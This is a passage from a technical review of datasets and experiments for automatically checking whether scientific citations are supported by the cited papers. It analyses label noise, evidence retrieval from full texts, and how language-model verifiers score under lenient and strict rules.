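A perfect verifier scores 100% only if all the gold labels are right. If 10 out of 100 labels are wrong, it scores 90%. Random label errors also shrink the differences between verifiers. With three possible labels and the same 10% error rate, a verifier that is right 80% of the time scores about 73%, so its true gap of 20 points from a perfect verifier appears as 17.

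Annotation errors can distort rare labels far more than the overall error rate suggests. Suppose 30 of 1,000 citations contradict their source, and annotators miss three of these and mislabel 18 others as contradictions. These 21 errors affect 2.1% of the citations, but 40% of the contradiction labels (18 of 45) are wrong.

| | Gold label "contradicts" | Any other gold label |
|---|---|---|
| Real contradictions (30) | 27 | 3 |
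| Other citations (970) | 18 | 952 |

Only 21 labels in 1,000 are wrong, so a perfect verifier has a measured accuracy of 97.9%. It finds every contradiction, but its measured recall on contradictions is 27 out of 45, or 0.60, which would lead a reader to conclude that it misses two in five. A verifier that made exactly the same mistakes as the annotators would score 1.00, and one trained on their labels may learn some of those mistakes.

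We don't know how many labels in Citation-Integrity are wrong, but the agreement figures allow a rough guess at how accurate the labels were before correction. If each citation has one right label, all annotators are equally reliable, and two annotators never make the same mistake, then two annotators agree only when both are right. Agreement was 59%, so each annotator would be right about 77% of the time (0.77 × 0.77 ≈ 0.59). A perfect verifier would therefore score about 77% against one annotator's uncorrected labels. The figure would be lower if annotators sometimes made the same mistake.

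The kappa of 0.31 reflects how hard the task was for people working alone. The published labels should be better, because Sarol and colleagues checked and corrected them after measuring agreement. For the first 30 papers, annotators met in pairs or as a group to settle their differences. For the other 70, one annotator labeled the citations to each paper and another reviewed and corrected the labels. One annotator then checked the whole corpus for consistency, and the senior investigator helped settle some of the problem cases.

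Still, nobody measured how much the checking helped. The reviewers of the last 70 papers could see their colleague's label, and they may easily have accepted a plausible one without rereading a long paper. A single reviewer can also apply the same mistaken rule throughout, which makes the labels consistent but wrong. Subject experts could test the labels by independently labeling a random sample of the finished corpus without seeing the existing ones. Until someone does this, we can't tell whether a verifier that scores 75% is wrong about a quarter of the citations or is close to the best score these labels allow.

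### Errors that annotators wrote themselves

Creating errors on purpose is one way to get more reliable labels. *SciCiteVal* (Liu, Zhou and Labbe, 2026) does this for some of its 1,034 citations, of which 302 are correct, 302 are incorrect and 430 are unrelated to the cited paper. Each citation comes with a passage from the full text of the source.

Annotators wrote the correct citations by adapting answers from QASA, a set of questions and answers about machine learning papers. They then distorted these citations to produce incorrect ones, for example by reversing a statement, changing a number or adding something that the passage does not contain. In one sentence, a random search through 300 combinations of settings became a search through 500. The annotator who makes such a change knows what is wrong and where, so there is little to disagree about.

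Only the unrelated citations come from real papers. The others test whether a verifier can detect a deliberate change to a correct sentence, much like the negations in SciFact. Authors who misremember a paper may not make the same changes. Each citation comes with its passage, so a verifier doesn't have to search the paper.

The unrelated citations could also inflate a weak verifier's score. A program that recognizes them and calls every other citation correct would get 732 of the 1,034 right, or 71%, without detecting any distortions.

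Detecting that a cited paper is on a different subject can be very easy. An earlier dataset, from Liu, Barhoumi and Labbé's *Miscitations in Scientific Papers*, paired 199 real citations with the abstracts of the cited papers. About half were mistaken citations of papers from a different research field, such as a sentence on measuring evaporation that cited a paper about how moths choose mates. A program classified 93% of the pairs correctly just by measuring how similar the two texts were. A journal would want to catch such errors, but catching them shows little about how a verifier handles a paper on the right subject.

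### Labels from a language model

Hiring people to read whole papers is expensive. *SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) instead used the language model GPT-4.1 to label 1,111 citations in eight fields, from medicine to geology, as "supported", "partially supported", "unsupported" or "uncertain".

Haan's software downloaded the cited paper as a PDF and cut it into overlapping pieces of 512 characters, or less than 100 words. A search program picked out the pieces most relevant to the claim. GPT-4.1 then received the claim, some details of the paper and these pieces, and assigned a label with an explanation. GPT-4.1 saw only short extracts, though the search covered the full texts and the dataset is often described as using them. The input in the training examples averages 811 tokens (words or parts of words).

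If the search misses the passage that supports a citation, the gold label may be "unsupported", and a better verifier that finds the passage will lose a point. More generally, a high score on SemanticCite means a verifier agrees with GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025, including when GPT-4.1 is wrong. Haan created the data mainly to train small, cheap models, for which occasional errors matter less.

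The examples that Haan gives for each label show how hard it is to draw the lines:

- A citing author states that the human genome has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and so does the source. This is "supported".
- The author states that exercise "guarantees" a 50% lower risk of heart disease, while the source mentions reductions of up to 50% in some studies. This is "partially supported".
- The author claims that coffee cures cancer, while the source has inconclusive evidence that compounds in coffee may lower the risk of some cancers. This is "unsupported".
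- The author claims that vitamin D prevents all cases of osteoporosis, while the source describes varying effectiveness. This is "uncertain".

A strict reader could call the claims about exercise and vitamin D contradicted, because "guarantees" and "all cases" conflict with results that vary. Under Sarol and colleagues' scheme, the exercise claim might well be labeled OVERSIMPLIFY, which they merge into the "not accurate" group. It would then count as an error in their dataset but as partly right in the other.

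Labels with similar names can also have different meanings. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (2026) uses a set of 250 citations in which "unsubstantiated" means that the citation contradicts the source. A separate label, "impossible to substantiate", covers citations that nobody could check against the cited paper. In Citation-Integrity, however, NOT_SUBSTANTIATE excludes contradictions. Anyone combining datasets or comparing scores on them therefore needs to read the label definitions first.

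### Errors that readers noticed

Another option is to collect mistakes that people have already found. *Detecting Reference Errors in Scientific Literature with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced 250 pairs of statements and references. Of these, 163 came from earlier studies of citation accuracy, 80 from PubPeer (a website where researchers comment on published papers), and 7 from published corrections.

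These errors occurred naturally, so they are more realistic than the distortions in SciCiteVal. But a reader had to notice an error before it could appear on PubPeer or in a correction, so subtle exaggerations that no one noticed are missing. The team also found the PubPeer pairs by looking for comments on papers that journals had retracted over problems with their references, and citations in such papers are probably worse than average. A verifier could do well on these pairs and still miss many of the errors that peer reviewers miss.

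*Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (2024) presents MissciPlus, a dataset on misinformation that appeals to a real scientific paper but misrepresents it. An earlier dataset, *Missci* (2024), sets out the faulty reasoning that leads from the paper to the false claim, and MissciPlus links that reasoning to passages in the paper.

Suppose a paper reports that a drug killed a virus in a laboratory dish, and a website cites it as proof that the drug cures patients. The relevant passage is accurate, easy to find, and mentions both the drug and the virus. The website's error is to assume, without saying so, that what works in a dish also works in people. A verifier that only matches the claim to the passage might answer "supports". It has to identify the assumption to reject the claim for the right reason.

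Scientists make this kind of leap too, so MissciPlus is relevant to citation checking. But its claims come from public misinformation and may go much further beyond the evidence than a careless sentence in a journal article. A good result on MissciPlus would be encouraging, but it would not show how often the verifier wrongly flags reasonable citations.

### Evidence in tables and figures

Although Citation-Integrity uses whole papers, Sarol and colleagues excluded citations whose evidence was in a table, a figure or the supplementary material. They describe such citations as fairly common. An author who cites an exact dose or a result for one group of patients may well have taken it from a table, and the corpus can't be used to test whether a verifier would find it there.

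Other researchers have built tests specifically for tables and charts. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *SciVer*, collected 3,000 claims about 1,113 computer science papers. (The 2021 competition on SciFact's data had the same name but is unrelated.) The 18 annotators were researchers in the fields of the papers, and they worked as follows:

1. The annotation software selected three tables or charts from a paper at random, with the surrounding paragraphs.
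2. An annotator wrote a true claim that a reader could check only with at least one of these tables or charts.
3. To get false claims, annotators introduced factual errors into true ones.
4. A second expert independently marked the evidence and the label, and a third settled any differences.

In SciVer, the experts' labels agreed for 94.0% of the claims, far more than in Citation-Integrity. But SciVer has only two labels, "entailed" and "refuted", and the annotators wrote each claim to be clearly one or the other, whereas many real citations fall in between.

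Wang and colleagues divided the claims into four types. Direct claims depend on one piece of information, parallel claims on several separate pieces, and sequential claims on a chain of steps. Analytical claims also require knowledge of the field. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Accuracy (%) | Direct | Parallel | Sequential | Analytical | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 100.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 93.8 |
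| o4-mini, the best model overall | 85.0 | 80.6 | 77.6 | 67.6 | 77.7 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 74.8 | 66.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 71.3 |

The human score is imprecise because it comes from two experts judging the same 40 claims. The 93.8% is 75 correct answers out of 80, and the 90% for analytical claims is 18 out of 20. The models are from early 2025 and well behind current ones, so the 16-point gap may have narrowed or closed since then.

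SciVer does not test models on whole papers either. Annotators removed sections such as related work and appendices, and the context for a test claim averages only 567 words, one chart and half a table. Even so, models had trouble finding the right information in it. When Wang and colleagues gave them only the evidence that experts had marked, accuracy rose from 63.8% to 73.3% for GPT-4o-mini and from 70.2% to 75.3% for the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

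Wang and colleagues examined Qwen's mistakes and found that the most common was failing to find or consider all the important evidence (32%), followed by misreading a table or chart (21%). In another 12% of cases, the model relied on the text and neglected the tables and charts. Missed evidence would probably be a bigger problem with a complete paper, which has many more places to look.

A newer dataset, *SciClaimEval* (2026), has 1,664 examples from 180 papers in machine learning, natural language processing and medicine. It uses claims from the papers themselves, and annotators create false examples by changing the table or figure instead of the claim. For instance, if a paper's authors claim that their method was the best, an annotator might alter the table so that another method has the highest score. This keeps a model from identifying false claims by their wording alone, which can happen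 with written negations. But a model might be able to spot signs of editing in the table or figure.

*SciClaimEval* provides tables both as images and in text formats such as HTML, so researchers can test whether a model struggles to read the image or to understand the numbers. In tests of 11 models, claims about figures were particularly hard, and the best model performed well below humans. The paper also describes related datasets, including MuSciClaims, whose figures often contain several charts, and MMSci-Eval, which presents tables as images.

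In both SciVer and SciClaimEval, each claim is about the paper that contains its evidence, and the claim's writer had that paper in front of them. By contrast, an author who cites a table in someone else's paper may have read it months earlier, confused two columns or copied the number from a review. Citation-Integrity has real citations but leaves out those that depend on tables, so none of these datasets shows how often a verifier would catch such mistakes.

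## Accuracy when the evidence must be found in the paper

Citation-Integrity includes marked evidence, so researchers can compare a verifier's accuracy on the same citations when it is given the marked passages and when it has to find passages in the paper itself. Sarol and colleagues made this comparison in 2024, and Mocan and colleagues did so in 2026. Their verifiers were less accurate when they had to find the evidence, but they also made many errors when given the marked passages.

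### How a program finds the passages

Suppose an author cites a trial for the claim "The drug lowers blood pressure in older men." The evidence is one sentence in the results: "Systolic readings fell by 8 mmHg in the treatment arm." Most programs look for that sentence in four steps.

1. Split the paper. Sarol and colleagues used single sentences. Ref Verifier, the tool built by Mocan and colleagues, uses overlapping windows of three sentences, or five if the claim is about a cause or a prediction.
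2. Rank the pieces. A keyword formula called BM25 scores each piece by the words it shares with the claim, with more weight on rare words. It would rank the sentence about systolic readings low, because the two share only "in" and "the". An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so it can match "systolic readings" to "blood pressure".
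3. Merge the two rankings. A common method gives each piece 1/(60 + rank) from each list and adds the two numbers. A piece that ranks fifth in both lists gets 0.031, which beats the 0.026 of a piece that ranks first in one and 40th in the other.
4. Rerank the best pieces. A slower model reads the claim together with each piece and scores the pair. The top few go to the judging stage.

A passage can be hard to understand out of context. For example, "the treatment arm" means little to a reader who doesn't know what the treatment was. Sadeghi and colleagues therefore supply the abstract as background, with an instruction that it should not override the passage.

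The alternative, and Ref Verifier's default, is to give a language model the whole paper. In *Understanding before verifying*, GPT-5-mini receives every sentence of the cited paper and selects up to ten. Language models sometimes shorten or reword text they copy, so software then matches each selected sentence to the original and discards any it can't match (fewer than 0.1%). This guarantees that every sentence kept is in the paper, though it may still be the wrong one.

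### The 2024 experiments on Citation-Integrity

Sarol and colleagues used BM25 to pick 60 sentences from each cited paper and a neural network to rerank them. They trained MultiVerS, the verifier designed to read whole abstracts, on HealthVer and then on their own corpus, and gave it the top 5, 10 or 20 sentences.

The top 20 sentences held about 54% of the marked evidence, and the top five about 30%. Adding the sentences around the citation to the search query made almost no difference.

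| F1, by what MultiVerS received | Accurate | Not accurate | Irrelevant | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Top 5 sentences | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Top 20 sentences | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Gold evidence | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The gain from using the top 20 sentences instead of the abstract was not statistically significant. Gold evidence raised macro-F1 by another 23 points, but about 17 of those points come from the "irrelevant" label, where an empty evidence field may often have revealed the answer. On the other two labels, F1 rose by only 9 or 10 points, so the overall gain may overstate how much the search limits accuracy.

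MultiVerS often chose the wrong label even when the search had found some of the evidence. It labeled about 63% of citations correctly when the search had found at least one marked sentence, and about 51% when it had found none. Even the 63% is ten points below the score with gold evidence. Irrelevant sentences among the 20 may have misled the model, or the search may have missed marked sentences that it needed.

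GPT-4 received the top five sentences and four worked examples. Its micro-F1 of 0.65 was the best of any model without gold evidence, but its F1 on inaccurate citations was only 0.09. It accepted 90% of the accurate citations and most of the inaccurate ones. GPT-4 is long out of date, but its scores show that a verifier can get a relatively high micro-F1 on this corpus by accepting nearly every citation.

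### Ref Verifier's search results

Mocan and colleagues measured how often at least one of the top three passages contained marked evidence, using 64 SciFact claims and 65 citations from Citation-Integrity.

| Hit rate in the top three | SciFact abstracts | Citation-Integrity papers |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 94% | 52% |
| Embeddings and a small reranker | not reported | 60% |
| Embeddings and a larger reranker | not reported | 69% |
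| GPT-5.6 Terra reading the whole text | 98% | 68% |

On whole papers, the embedding model placed a marked passage in its top ten for 75% of citations, so it often found the evidence but ranked it too low. Reranking corrected most of these low rankings. A reranker that sees only those ten passages can't help with the other 25% of citations.

GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model from July 2026, did no better on whole papers than the larger reranker. The two scores, 68% and 69%, differ by a single citation. Terra's advantage was that it also produced the verdict in the same call.

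The same rate is harder to reach on papers than on abstracts, because three passages cover most of an abstract but very little of a paper. Three windows of three sentences can contain nine of the ten sentences in a typical abstract. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (Koneru, Wu and Rajtmajer, 2026) reports an average of 367 sentences per paper, excluding abstracts and references, across 2,257 social and behavioral science papers, and nine sentences are 2.5% of that average.

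Even a program that picks windows at random would do well on abstracts. If each window starts one sentence after the last, a ten-sentence abstract has eight windows, and three picked at random contain a given sentence about 70% of the time. In a paper of 367 sentences, the chance is about 2.5%. The embedding model's 94% on abstracts is therefore not far above chance, while its 52% on papers is many times higher than chance. A high hit rate on abstracts is weak evidence that a program can search a paper.

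Some of the passages counted as misses in papers may be valid evidence that the annotators did not mark. When James and colleagues had several language models mark the evidence in machine learning papers, the models usually agreed on the core evidence but differed in how much surrounding text they included and which of several valid passages they picked. But a hit is easier where the annotators marked a whole section.

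### Lenient and strict verdicts on gold evidence

Mocan and colleagues next gave the tool gold evidence from four datasets. One of them, SCitance, is a variant of SciFact that keeps the original citing sentences instead of the rewritten claims. A language model wrote the false versions of these sentences.

| Dataset | Lenient accuracy | Strict accuracy | Lenient macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
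| SCitance | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Citation-Integrity | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| SciCiteVal | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

Lenient accuracy was much higher than strict accuracy because the tool often hedged. The two rules differ only in whether "partially supported" counts as "supports" or as NEI, so the 40-point gap on Citation-Integrity means that at least 40 of every 100 verdicts were "partially supported" for citations that the annotators considered accurate. On SciFact, at least 26 of every 100 were "partially supported" for claims labeled "supports".

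About 64% of the citations in Citation-Integrity are accurate if those labeled INDIRECT are counted as accurate. If the test sample had the same mix, the tool gave hedged verdicts on at least five of every eight accurate citations, even though it was given the marked evidence. A reviewer who followed up every "partially supported" verdict would spend a lot of time on good citations, but ignoring those verdicts would mean missing the exaggerations they are meant to catch.

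Neither rule gives credit for catching those exaggerations on Citation-Integrity, where their gold label is "not accurate". A useful third score would treat "partially supported" as a flag and count how many flawed citations and how many accurate ones are flagged.

Strictness also affects how common citation errors seem to be. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems that write cited answers from the literature. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18% on identical answers, depending on how strict the verifier was. The verifiers mostly agreed on which citations were supported but often disagreed on which to flag. A journal that switched verifiers could therefore measure a several times higher error rate without any change in its papers.

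### Verdicts on passages the tool found itself

Mocan and colleagues took 100 citations from Citation-Integrity and compared verdicts based on the gold passages with verdicts based on the top three passages the tool found. All scores are lenient. "Effort" is how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Gold passages | Found passages | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | low | 0.59 | 0.54 | 5 |
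| GPT-5.4 nano | high | 0.65 | 0.58 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | medium | 0.62 | 0.52 | 10 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | not applicable | 0.64 | 0.47 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | low | 0.72 | 0.59 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | medium | 0.73 | 0.64 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | high | 0.72 | 0.62 | 10 |

With 100 citations, each score has a margin of error of about nine points, so the nine-point fall at medium effort is imprecise. But all seven configurations got worse, so having to search for the evidence probably lowers accuracy. The seven results are not independent, because they are based on the same citations.

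GPT-5.6 Terra performed best both with gold passages and when the evidence had to be found in the paper, and more reasoning did not clearly help it. GPT-5.4 nano and Nemotron 3 Ultra scored almost the same on gold passages but 11 points apart on found ones, so picking a model by its gold-passage score could lead to a poor choice.

In a sample with the corpus's mix of labels, a program that accepted every citation would be right about 64% of the time under lenient scoring, which equals the tool's best result with found passages. The tool is still more useful than such a program if it catches some of the errors, but accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether it does, and Mocan and colleagues don't report macro-F1 or results by label for the found passages.

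### How much of the fall comes from the search

Ref Verifier's lenient accuracy falls 27 points, from 0.91 on SciFact with gold evidence to 0.64 on Citation-Integrity with passages found by search. Searching would hardly lower the SciFact score, since the hit rate there is 98%. Accuracy on Citation-Integrity with gold passages is 0.73, so by this reckoning 18 of the 27 points are unrelated to finding the evidence and nine come from the search. The split is 19 and 13 at low effort and 19 and 10 at high effort, so the search accounts for a third to two fifths of the fall.

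The 18-point difference does not measure how much harder it is to judge evidence from a whole paper, because the datasets differ in several other ways.

Claim style is one of them. SCitance uses original citing sentences but still takes its evidence from abstracts, and the tool's accuracy on it is 0.78, 13 points below its accuracy on SciFact. Unedited sentences may lower accuracy by more than 13 points, because SCitance's false sentences contain obvious negations that make them easy to spot.

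Citation-Integrity also counts some reasonable verdicts as errors. NEI is a reasonable verdict for the vague ETIQUETTE citations, as is "partially supported" for most oversimplified or weakly substantiated ones. These citations make up a quarter of the corpus, so a tool that gave a sensible verdict on every citation might score only about 0.75.

Label noise could have a similar effect. If one gold label in five were wrong at random, a verifier that is right 91% of the time would score about 74%. SciFact also has some wrong labels, but its annotators agreed far more often.

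These effects overlap and add up to much more than 18 points, so they can't all apply in full. Separating them would require the tool's results for each of the eight original labels.

*Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* provides further evidence that real citations are hard to verify even when the model doesn't have to read a long text. Given only abstracts, the language model Qwen-Max had a macro-F1 of 84.9 on SciFact's claims and 34.4 on 222 real citations. Part of the drop must come from abstracts that lack the evidence, since people labeled these citations by checking the cited papers.

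The nine points attributed to the search are also uncertain because about 7% of the citations in the corpus are irrelevant and have no gold passages. A tool given no passages for such a citation will correctly answer NEI, but it might answer something else when given three passages from its own search. In a sample of 100 citations, such errors could explain up to seven of the nine points, and they would be errors of judgment rather than failures to find evidence.

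### Eight complete manuscripts

Mocan and colleagues also ran the whole tool on eight manuscripts with 145 confirmed pairs of citing sentences and references. It found every citing sentence and assigned 86% of the claims to their citations correctly. Its verdicts had an accuracy of 0.71, counting only exact matches among four possible verdicts.

The tool labeled 25 of 118 claims "partially supported" where the annotator had chosen "supported". If the accuracy refers to the same 118 claims, these cases make up about three quarters of the errors, and lenient scoring would have raised the accuracy to at least 0.92. Even that would not show that the tool is good at catching bad citations, because the manuscripts contained few of them.

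The tool also found 91% of the relevant evidence, far more than on Citation-Integrity. That share may be too high, because the annotator started from the passages the tool proposed and added ones it had missed, but may have overlooked others. The 0.71 figure is more trustworthy because the annotator assigned verdicts without seeing the tool's, though it rests on one person's judgment.

Many citations never reach this stage because the tool can't obtain the cited paper. In a separate test on 992 references from 23 papers, it could download only 57.6% of the cited papers. It obtained 86% in computer science and physics, 52% in mathematics and 35% in biomedicine. Just over half of the missing papers had no free copy anywhere. The tool occasionally got only the first pages of a paywalled paper and returned "not supported" instead of warning that the text was incomplete.

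Eleven experienced reviewers tried the tool and found it useful, with a median rating of 6 out of 7. They were reluctant to accept a "supported" verdict without checking it, and several complained that small differences in terminology caused "partially supported" verdicts. One would have changed about a third of these verdicts to "supported". A typical manuscript took 11 minutes, most of it spent downloading papers.

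### Whole papers or selected passages

Current language models can read a complete paper at once, without a search for relevant passages. When several teams compared the two approaches in 2026, models usually did slightly worse with the whole paper than with a good selection of passages.

Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison in *Peerify*, a benchmark for checking what peer reviewers write about a manuscript. As a control, they asked five models whether each of 500 claims from 100 machine learning papers was supported by its source paper. The models received the full paper, ten retrieved passages of about 130 words each, or the paragraph the claim came from.

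| Accuracy | Whole paper | Retrieved passages | Gold paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.866 | 0.904 | 0.988 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.792 | 0.852 | 0.958 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.764 | 0.844 | 0.860 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.618 | 0.814 | 0.872 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.753 | 0.860 | 0.816 |

All five models did better with retrieved passages than with the whole paper. For o4-mini, a perfect search would have added another eight points. However, every claim in this test is true of its paper, so the results measure how often a verifier recognizes support but not how often it catches an error. A program that always answered "supported" would score 1.00.

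Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues read 150 of the errors made with retrieved passages. In 55%, the model had the right passage but rejected it as insufficient because of a small detail, such as an exact count that the passage did not repeat. In 36%, the search had missed the passage, and the rest were malformed answers. Excessive strictness thus caused more of these errors than the search did, which may also be true for Ref Verifier.

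There is less evidence on real citations. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* tested Qwen-Plus with the full text of the cited paper and with only the abstract and the ten sentences most similar to the citation. Macro-F1 was 35.1 with the full text and 38.1 with the selection. With the full text, F1 was lower on flawed citations (10.9 versus 19.6) and higher on supported ones (82.6 versus 78.9), so the full text may have made the model more inclined to accept a citation. In *ScholarStack* (2026), a language model judged 37 of 80 claim-paper pairs correctly from the full text and 41 from a condensed version a quarter of the length. The difference of four pairs could easily be chance, but getting fewer than half right with the full text is a poor result.

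Whether a model does better with the whole paper or with selected paragraphs may depend on what it has to find. Koneru and colleagues asked four models to extract a paper's main hypothesis and then the statistics that tested it. For hypotheses, the average F1 was 0.39 with the whole paper, 0.50 with the best selection of paragraphs and 0.73 with the gold paragraph. For statistics, the average was slightly higher with the whole paper (0.24) than with a simple selection of five paragraphs (0.20), and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with the whole paper than with any selection. Even with the gold paragraph, the average for statistics was only about 0.52. These results are relevant to checking a number in a citation, though extracting statistics is a different task from judging a claim.

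### Rewriting the claim before the search

A citing sentence often contains material that the cited paper was never meant to support, and this can mislead the search. *Understanding before verifying* therefore has GPT-5-mini rewrite the claim in three steps. In the invented example "Because hypertension is a growing burden, clinics should consider drug X, which lowers blood pressure [12] and is cheap," the model first keeps only the part that reference 12 has to support. It then makes the cited study the subject: "The study found that drug X lowers blood pressure." If the reference has to support several points, the model joins them with "and" so that the verifier checks each one.

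The table gives the share of marked sentences that each search found, and the average macro-F1 of nine small trained classifiers that judged the results.

| Search method | Claim used for the search | Marked sentences found | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords and reranker, top 25 | Original | 38% | 0.425 |
| Keywords and reranker, top 25 | Rewritten | 45% | 0.430 |
| GPT-5-mini reads all sentences, picks up to 10 | Original | 50% | 0.439 |
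| GPT-5-mini reads all sentences, picks up to 10 | Rewritten | 64% | 0.551 |
| None, gold evidence supplied | | 100% | 0.550 |

Raising the share of annotator-marked sentences that the search found from 38% to 50% barely changed the verdicts, but at 64% the classifiers did as well as with gold evidence. For some verifiers, evidence from an automatic search can therefore work as well as evidence chosen by human annotators, even though the search misses about a third of the sentences they marked. Many of the marked sentences are redundant, since the annotators marked about seven per claim.

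The result does not mean that the problem is solved, because these classifiers are weak even with gold evidence and may be unable to benefit from anything better. GPT-5-mini, the best of 18 classifiers, scored 0.60 at most with the original claims and searches, 0.69 with rewriting, and 0.75 with claims and evidence prepared by people. The test set has only 144 citations. The procedure costs just over one cent per citation, nearly all of it for reading the cited paper.

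### When the search costs almost nothing

Monajatipoor, Mohaghegh and colleagues (2026) provide a counterexample in *From Noisy Retrieval to Decision Evidence*. They tested GPT-5.5 on 260 questions about clinical trials, each asking how a treatment performed on a given outcome relative to the trial's comparator. Accuracy was 91.2% with snippets retrieved from the trial report, close to the 93.1% with the gold evidence.

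On SciFact, the same model scored 70.0% with retrieved abstract sentences and 91.3% with gold evidence. A gap of this size is plausible when the verifier also has to find the right paper. In *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers* (2026), two models scored 86% and 79% with the gold abstracts but 62% when they had to search PubMed.

Evidence for the trial questions is probably easier to find because the questions name the exact outcome and trial reports present outcomes in a fairly standard way. A citing sentence rarely specifies the comparison and the outcome so precisely. The snippets were also short, and Monajatipoor and colleagues give few details about how they were selected, so much of the searching may have been done before the model saw them. A verifier that only checks treatment effects in trial reports might lose little accuracy when it has to find the evidence itself, but its score would be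 a poor guide to how it handles other citations.

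## Abstract and full text compared on the same claims

Ref Verifier is much less accurate on Citation-Integrity than on SciFact, but the two datasets differ in their claims and labels as well as in how much text the tool has to read. A cleaner test would give a verifier the same claims twice, once with the abstract and once with the full text, and change nothing else. Any difference in the verdicts beyond chance would then come from the evidence.

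Comparing abstracts with full text can hide a large effect if the claims change along with the evidence. For *Evidence Inference 2.0*, DeYoung, Lehman and colleagues (2020) hired doctors to write questions about clinical trials. Each question names a treatment, a comparison and an outcome, and a program must decide whether the treatment significantly raised the outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. Their model had a macro-F1 of 0.780 on full reports and 0.776 on abstracts, but the abstract test has only 6,375 of the 12,616 questions because it leaves out those whose evidence is in the body.

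If a model that read only abstracts had to answer all 12,616 questions, it would have to guess on those the abstracts don't answer. A model that saw the questions without any evidence scored 0.51. If the guesses were about that accurate, the abstract-only model might score about 0.65 overall, some 13 points below the full-text model, even though the two appear tied.

### DeepSciVerify and SCitance

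Sadeghi and colleagues kept the claims fixed when they tested DeepSciVerify, their citation checker that reads the abstract first. They used SCitance, a set of 656 citances derived from SciFact. Of these, 251 are supported, 225 are contradicted and 180 are labelled NEI (not enough information). The supported citances keep the citing authors' wording, but GPT-3.5 wrote the contradicted ones by negating real citances, often with the obvious cues that Mocan and colleagues noticed.

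DeepSciVerify works as follows:

1. GPT-5.4 reads the citance and the abstract. If its verdict is "supports" or "contradicts", that verdict is final.
2. If the verdict is NEI, software looks for the full text, cuts it into chunks and picks the two closest in meaning to the citance.
3. GPT-4 reads these chunks together with the abstract and gives the final verdict, which can again be NEI.

Sadeghi and colleagues give the chunk size as 5,000 tokens in one place and 3,000 characters in another. Two 5,000-token chunks could hold most of a paper, but two 3,000-character chunks would hold only about two pages.

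The models were chosen by first comparing how readily each one answers NEI, using abstracts for the 565 training and development citances. The table shows the share of NEI claims each model recognized in that comparison and its micro-F1 on the 91 test citances. In the last column, a model that answered NEI from the abstract could also use passages from the full text.

| Model | NEI claims recognized | Two labels, abstract | Three labels, abstract | Three labels, full text if needed |
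|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74% | 91.9 | 82.2 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 87.8 | 74.4 | 79.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 86.5 | 74.4 | 75.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 93.2 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| DeepSciVerify | | | | 86.7 |

GPT-5.4 recognized the most "not enough information" (NEI) claims, but it also answered NEI for 33% of the supported ones. These errors lower its score when it is used alone, while in DeepSciVerify they only cause more claims to be checked against the full text.

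All four models scored 10 to 13 points lower when "not enough information" (NEI) was a possible answer. The two-label test includes only claims that the abstract settles, but a reviewer can't know in advance which claims those are. The two-label test also ranks the models differently, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 ahead of GPT-4.

### How much the full text added

DeepSciVerify settled 61 of the 91 claims (67%) from the abstract and got 57 of them right. Its overall score was 86.7, which is 4.5 points above the best result from abstracts alone, GPT-4's 82.2.

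The 4.5-point difference is about four claims. Micro-F1 equals accuracy when all three labels are counted, so the two scores are consistent with 78 and 74 correct labels out of 90. Even if DeepSciVerify correctly labeled every claim that GPT-4 did, plus four more, a split that one-sided would occur by chance about one time in eight. Sadeghi and colleagues also advise caution because the test set is small.

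GPT-4 may not have done worse with full text, even though its score fell from 82.2 to 81.3. These scores fit 74 correct answers out of 90 with abstracts and 74 out of 91 with full text, so one claim may have been missing from the abstract-only test. Counted the same way, GPT-5.4 got five more answers right with full text, and the other two models each got two more.

These before-and-after scores are the paper's cleanest comparison because they compare each model with itself. But the "full text" condition sometimes lacked the full text, since the software found it for only 73 of the 85 papers cited in the test set.

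GPT-5.4's gain shrinks from five correct answers to one when answers are scored only on whether the paper supports the claim. The other four must come mainly from telling contradicted claims apart from those labelled "not enough information" (NEI), and GPT-3.5 wrote the contradicted claims.

DeepSciVerify changes both the model and the evidence in its second stage, which corrected 13 claims that GPT-5.4 had left as NEI. GPT-4, the second-stage model, is less prone to answer NEI than GPT-5.4 and is given the abstract again, so it might have settled some of the 13 without any passages. Running the second stage on the abstract alone would show how many, but Sadeghi and colleagues don't report such a test.

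The score was 86.7 with one way of choosing the passages and 83.3 when GPT-5.4 picked them from the full text, a difference of three claims. The choice of passages seems to matter a little, though a difference this small could also be chance.

### Scoring full-text verdicts with abstract labels

SCitance's NEI labels almost certainly apply only to abstracts, since each citance is paired with an abstract and SciFact's annotators read nothing else. A verifier can therefore be marked wrong for finding support in the body of a paper.

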